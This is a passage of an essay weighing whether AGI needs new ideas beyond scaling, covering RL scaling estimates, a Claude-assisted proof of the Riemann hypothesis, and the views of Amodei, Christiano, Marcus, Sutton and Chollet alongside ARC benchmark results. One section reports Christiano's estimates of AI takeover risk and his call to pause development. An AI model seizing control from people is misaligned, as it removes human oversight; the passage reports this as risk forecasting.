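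There is much less evidence for RL. Ord worked from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute, though the rounded figures give closer to 4,000. A later chart of training from o1 to o3 fits the higher estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

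Ord concluded that scaling RL had been cheap only because it started from almost nothing. When RL is 1% of the cost of training, a tenfold increase adds little to the total. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He estimated that RL would need a millionfold increase to produce a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and expected the cheap gains to end within another jump or two.

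In a reply titled *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts much of this but treats the figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt". That figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with no absolute numbers, and a different RL algorithm has shown more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at much smaller scale. Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

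The reply seems stronger on the point that matters here. Ord measured one company's early algorithm, and if a better algorithm can double the slope, the limit he found was partly a limit of the early one. Progress since then has not looked like the end of a trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found in October 2026 that pretraining, RL, inference compute and agent software had all kept delivering gains, as he had forecast in March 2025. But the weak scaling hypothesis would predict that the slope depends on the algorithm.

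### What the methods achieved in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an informal version: the number of primes up to *n* differs by not much more than √n from the number expected if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime.

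*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's letter, in which he divides the credit between himself and Claude. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, one of which was already new and surprising, and he steered the work to the right analogous setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He counts tens of striking steps by Claude, including its choice of √X for the length of a chain of theta lifts (a construction from the theory of automorphic forms) in a sum of length X, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

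The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community verified it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035 only a week earlier. Aaronson adds that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

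A model that can do this is far beyond what most people in 2020 expected from GPT-3's descendants. But the result is seriously limited as evidence for the no-new-insights claim, because mathematics is the subject where RL on checkable answers should work best, since a program can mark every attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, but much of what people do can't be tested that way.

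Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quantifies a similar gap using the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps this large are hard to explain by measurement alone, though the comparison is rough because the benchmark estimates are extrapolations and the companies measured different work.

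Ord had suggested a reason for such a gap in AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model can learn up to about 16 bits from every token. In RL on a long problem, it may generate 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, which is one bit. He guessed that RL would therefore produce deep ability in the areas developers choose to train and much less spillover into others. If that fully explains the gap, developers can work on it with richer rewards and more varied tasks, which Christiano would call details. The no-new-insights claim is in doubt only if learning from messy, slow, ambiguous experience requires something nobody yet knows how to build.

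### Amodei and Christiano in 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the growing importance of RL has not changed his view of scaling. In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what had become of the scaling hypothesis now that RL mattered so much. Amodei answered that he still held the view he had set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever new methods matter very little, and that the important factors are compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of technical conditions that keep the calculation stable. He considers this basically the same as Sutton's lesson. He dates the document to 2017, but he also recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018.

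On this account, RL is one more scalable objective, and its gains follow the same pattern as pretraining, with accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of training time on a wide range of tasks. Amodei also expects RL to gain breadth as pretraining did. Generalisation improved from GPT-1 to GPT-2 when the training data went from a narrow collection of fiction to a broad sweep of the web, and he sees RL moving from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. This directly answers Ord's worry about narrowness, though Amodei has an obvious interest in being right. His list also takes for granted its hardest item, "an objective that can keep scaling", which is easy to name for mathematics but much harder to name for writing a novel.

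He concedes some of this. Models need trillions of words to learn from, far more than a person does, and he calls this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He gives 90% odds that within ten years AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". His one basic doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, but he says that what models learn from checkable tasks already carries over to these a good deal.

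Christiano now sounds much less tentative than in 2016. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that in a Toronto lecture that month he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. These are one person's judgements, but if they are right, there is little time for anyone to discover how thinking works before AGI arrives. They also fall at the early end of the ten to twenty years he gave in 2016. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world a decade ago.

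He expects this short timescale because AI is taking over AI research. He called the autumn's surge in mathematics a warning and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning, which he considers similar but messier and more limited by compute (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He wants developers to slow down at once, which he described as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" until better safeguards exist (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In the interview with Patel, he specifically asked for a pause in algorithmic progress.

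That request does not fit well with the idea that only compute matters, because Christiano evidently expects better algorithms to make a large and dangerous difference. He also expects AI systems to find many of these algorithms, and some might involve fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. A system that found such ideas would still be prosaic by the 2016 standard, but systems built on them would not be.

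## The dissenters and the replies to them

The best-known critics of scaling disagree with one another almost as much as they do with its supporters. Gary Marcus thinks developers build too little structure into their systems, while Sutton thinks language models already depend too much on human knowledge.

### What Marcus claimed

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten weaknesses of the neural networks of the time. Among other things, they needed enormous amounts of data, had no natural way to represent a clause inside a sentence, and could not tell causes from correlations. Small changes to their input also caused errors. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added irrelevant sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

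Marcus traced many of these weaknesses to one fault, which he had found in experiments in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, and adding units or layers did not help. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in that place.

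A person sees that the rule is to copy the input, whatever it is. Marcus wanted machines to have this ability through symbol manipulation, which uses explicit variables and rules that work for any value, as in algebra or computer code. He concluded that deep learning had to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. He conceded that with infinite data and compute, little else might be needed, so he and Christiano disagreed mainly about how much data and compute it is practical to use.

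Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had proposed training networks to predict the next frame of a film, which needs no labels. In the 2018 paper, Marcus thought this useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Pretraining applies the same principle to text, and it gave later models much of the breadth that Marcus thought they would lack.

In his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them, and that they are only observations, which might stop holding. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. The essay is more hesitant than that description or its title. He wrote that deep learning "may" already be running into limits and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns.

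Marcus makes three claims in these texts, and the evidence for each is different. He says that training ever larger language models on ever more text will not produce AGI, that AGI needs symbolic tools, and that failures such as invented facts and poor reasoning will persist as models grow.

### Scaling alone

The claim that scaling alone would not produce AGI has held up fairly well. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, pointed out that people had really believed the opposite. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Nobody has since reached AGI by enlarging a text predictor, and every leading developer has added reinforcement learning and tools. But the GPT-3 paper had already said in 2020 that text prediction alone would probably hit limits, and developers changed course before anyone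 found out how far pure scaling could go.

In the 2025 article Marcus also expected reasoning models to do well mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate plenty of verified data. That was a good forecast of where the largest gains would come. He also wrote that a reliable AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas", which contradicts the no-new-insights claim. The failure of pure scaling doesn't show that new ideas are needed, because the methods developers added were mostly old.

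### Failures that were supposed to last

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of simple prompts that GPT-3 got wrong. In one, somebody pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six prompts that the original had failed, and it got four unambiguously right (*My Bet*, 2022).

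Six prompts are a tiny sample, and the newer model may have been trained on them, since they were public. The full title of Alexander's post attributes the improvement to size, but the newer version was probably no larger than the original and had been given more training in following instructions. The retest is therefore better evidence that such failures disappear than that scaling is the cause.

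In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that any given prompt was now more likely to get a right answer, but he saw no reason to think the underlying fault, the lack of a model of the world, had been fixed. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same. In a further reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had wrongly attributed to him the claim that the failures *prove* statistical AI is a dead end.

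This dispute reflects a disagreement about what a world model is. Marcus treats it as a distinct ability that a system has or lacks, while Alexander suspects that pattern-matching becomes a world model when there is enough of it. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody supposes that she lacked a component that adults have. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether his account was true. He gave a 66% chance that the first AGI would not depend on people deliberately adding the kind of neurosymbolic system Marcus describes, and a 40% chance that it would involve no further paradigm shift. The latter prediction is close to the claim that AGI needs no new insights, so in 2022 one of Marcus's best-known opponents thought that claim was more likely false than true.

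Marcus's claim did poorly as a forecast about particular prompts. Read more broadly, as a forecast that models would go on making *some* foolish mistakes, it is safe but hard to refute, because a critic can always look for new ones. The claim is most useful when it names kinds of failure in advance, as Marcus does in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (2025), which lists hallucinations (invented facts), factuality, reasoning, outliers and generalisation. Models still invent facts in 2026, so he has a good case there, but his case on reasoning is much weaker. By November, Marcus was arguing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that even if reliability is improving, it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That may be true, but it concerns the return on an investment, whereas the 2018 paper was about what neural networks can learn.

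### Are current systems neurosymbolic?

Marcus thinks events have vindicated his call for symbolic tools. He argued this about two reasoning models in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), and more forcefully in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. The later article describes a 3,167-line component at the centre of Claude Code. Much of it is a single if-then conditional with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, which Marcus calls classical symbolic AI. He writes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He says the same of code interpreters, because when a model runs a program, a symbolic system does an important part of the work.

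The obvious reply is that he used to recommend something different. In 2018 he wanted "microprocessor-like operations" inside neural networks, and suggested that builders look for hypotheses in the innate machinery of the human mind, such as its ways of representing variables, objects and space. In an agent, by contrast, the network learns when to write a program and what to put in it, and the interpreter is ordinary software that has no built-in knowledge of the problem. And if the conditionals in the code around a model make a system neurosymbolic, then so is almost every commercial product that contains a neural network.

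Marcus's 2022 essay, though, already counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it ran a search through possible moves alongside its neural networks, so he hasn't simply changed his criteria since then. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church" and admit in a footnote that people dispute whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They also say neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

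If AlphaGo was neurosymbolic, as it is under the broad definition, then researchers knew how to combine networks with symbolic programs by March 2016, eight months before Christiano's post. An AGI that needed such a combination would therefore still be prosaic. Marcus's evidence, if it holds, counts against the strong scaling hypothesis but not against the no-new-insights claim. It counts against the bitter lesson only where the symbolic part contains human knowledge of the subject, which a general-purpose interpreter does not contain.

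### Marcus on the Riemann proof

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. A brilliant mathematician had guided the work, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built. Few other subjects have such a library, or any comparable way to verify an answer. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

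Marcus is right about the guidance, since Alpöge chose the direction. Mathlib is also his best example of hand-built knowledge in a recent success. But a library for stating and checking proofs is different from a source of ideas, and Alpöge credits the astonishing steps to Claude. The comparison with Deep Blue seems weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model.

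Marcus also said that the proof was 250,000 pages long and that, as far as he had heard, it had introduced no new techniques or concepts. In a statement that was already public, Alpöge described "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas" in the simplified setting where the work began, and predicted that the proof would become far shorter, which it did within days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a check of the shortened version. That version would fill about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page.

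Marcus's point about verification is still strong, but it may be less reassuring than he suggests. Yudkowsky, as Mowshowitz quotes him, counts "make AI better at making AI" among the things one can definitely test. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, for example. If AI research is even partly checkable, methods that work only on checkable problems could still help find whatever is missing.

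### Why Sutton does not claim the credit

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", disagrees with the many people who regard language models as its greatest success. He also disagrees with Marcus's remedy. He told Nature that the lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation but not what would happen if it acted, because its training text records other people's words and not the results of its own choices. He also holds that intelligence requires a goal, and he does not count predicting the next token as one because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Finally, he objected that after training, a model no longer learns from what happens to it.

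Sutton sees language models as a mixed case. They use enormous amounts of computation, as the bitter lesson recommends, but they also put human knowledge into a machine, as the hand-built chess programs of the 1990s did. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because experience doesn't run out as text does. If he is right, language models will one day be another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and lost.

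Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed described their alternative in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continually from experience. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating. They therefore think training on synthetic data, which other programs generate, is "a big mistake". In Sutton's judgement, language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

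The main technical obstacle is that a network that keeps learning tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton's group developed a method called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values so that part of the network can always learn. Sutton says the ideas behind this method make forgetting "totally curable". The target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, but Oak Lab has yet to show anything close to that.

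The natural reply is that language models no longer learn only from human text. A reasoning model trained by RL on checkable answers also learns from the outcome of its own behaviour, and the training gives it something like a goal. Patel made a version of this argument, using competition mathematics as his example. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case, because a machine can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to act to learn the consequences of an action in the world.

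This is close to the worry about checkable tasks, and the reply only partly answers it. RL now also covers coding and other work with tools, where an action does have results that the model must observe. But learning still stops when training ends. An agent can keep notes and read them later, but its parameters stay the same, so it does not learn continually in Sutton's sense. Developers partly compensate by releasing new models often. It is unknown whether that is good enough for a job that takes years to learn.

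Even if Sutton's programme succeeded, though, it would hardly refute Christiano. It consists of neural networks, RL and better ways to keep a network learning, and Christiano's 2016 sketch relied on RL more heavily than today's developers do. If Oak Lab built an AGI, language models would have been a detour, but the AGI might well be prosaic. That depends on whether the missing methods are refinements of known algorithms, as continual backpropagation appears to be, or something less familiar.

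### What the ARC tests measured

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He objected to testing skill itself because, with enough training data, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task. He designed ARC to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules need only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

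For years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% on the original test in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5% in 2024. Those scores are some of the best evidence that larger text predictors were missing something. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% using a great deal of inference compute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, replaced the puzzles with harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

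| Test | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra); 79% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | none | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores also bear on Marcus's claim that surrounding software, not scaling, explains recent progress. On the standard setup, scores rose from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months. If that setup stayed the same, the gain came from the models. Changing the setup but keeping the same model then added almost 30 points, so the setup also mattered, but less than the models did on this benchmark. We can't tell from the scores how much of the models' gain came from size, RL or practice on similar games.

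Symbolic programs can still solve some of these puzzles very cheaply. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. In a competition that limits computing power, Case and Danger combined it with the previous year's best neural entry and scored 31.53%. The program searches for rules using hand-written pattern-matchers, so it supports Marcus's view when compute is scarce. Large models score much higher, which fits Sutton's account of what happens when compute is plentiful.

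Chollet never said that passing ARC would amount to AGI. When o3 did well in 2024, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that criterion, the adapted run's 100% does not settle whether AGI has arrived, particularly as models still fall short on the standard setup. But people clearly outperformed machines on ARC-AGI-3 for only about eight months, compared with more than four years on the original test. Chollet was right that pretraining alone left a gap, but RL and longer reasoning nearly closed it without the departure from deep learning that many of his readers expected.

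### Are ideas the bottleneck again?

In November 2025, Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that making models another 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He once said of deep learning that the ideas had all been there, so this is a striking change. His new view also suits his company, Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and can't hope to outspend the largest developers. Better methods and more compute arrived together in 2026, so that year's rapid progress doesn't refute him.

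Most researchers shared some of these doubts in early 2025. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published that March, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The survey predates most of the advances described here. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach, so someone who expected AGI to need much more RL could have answered "unlikely" and still agreed with Christiano.

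The closest thing to an update is the 2026 report of AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The report is the judgement of 12 people, not a survey. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. More reasoning time requires more inference compute, so part of what the panel expects to replace scaling also relies on more computation.
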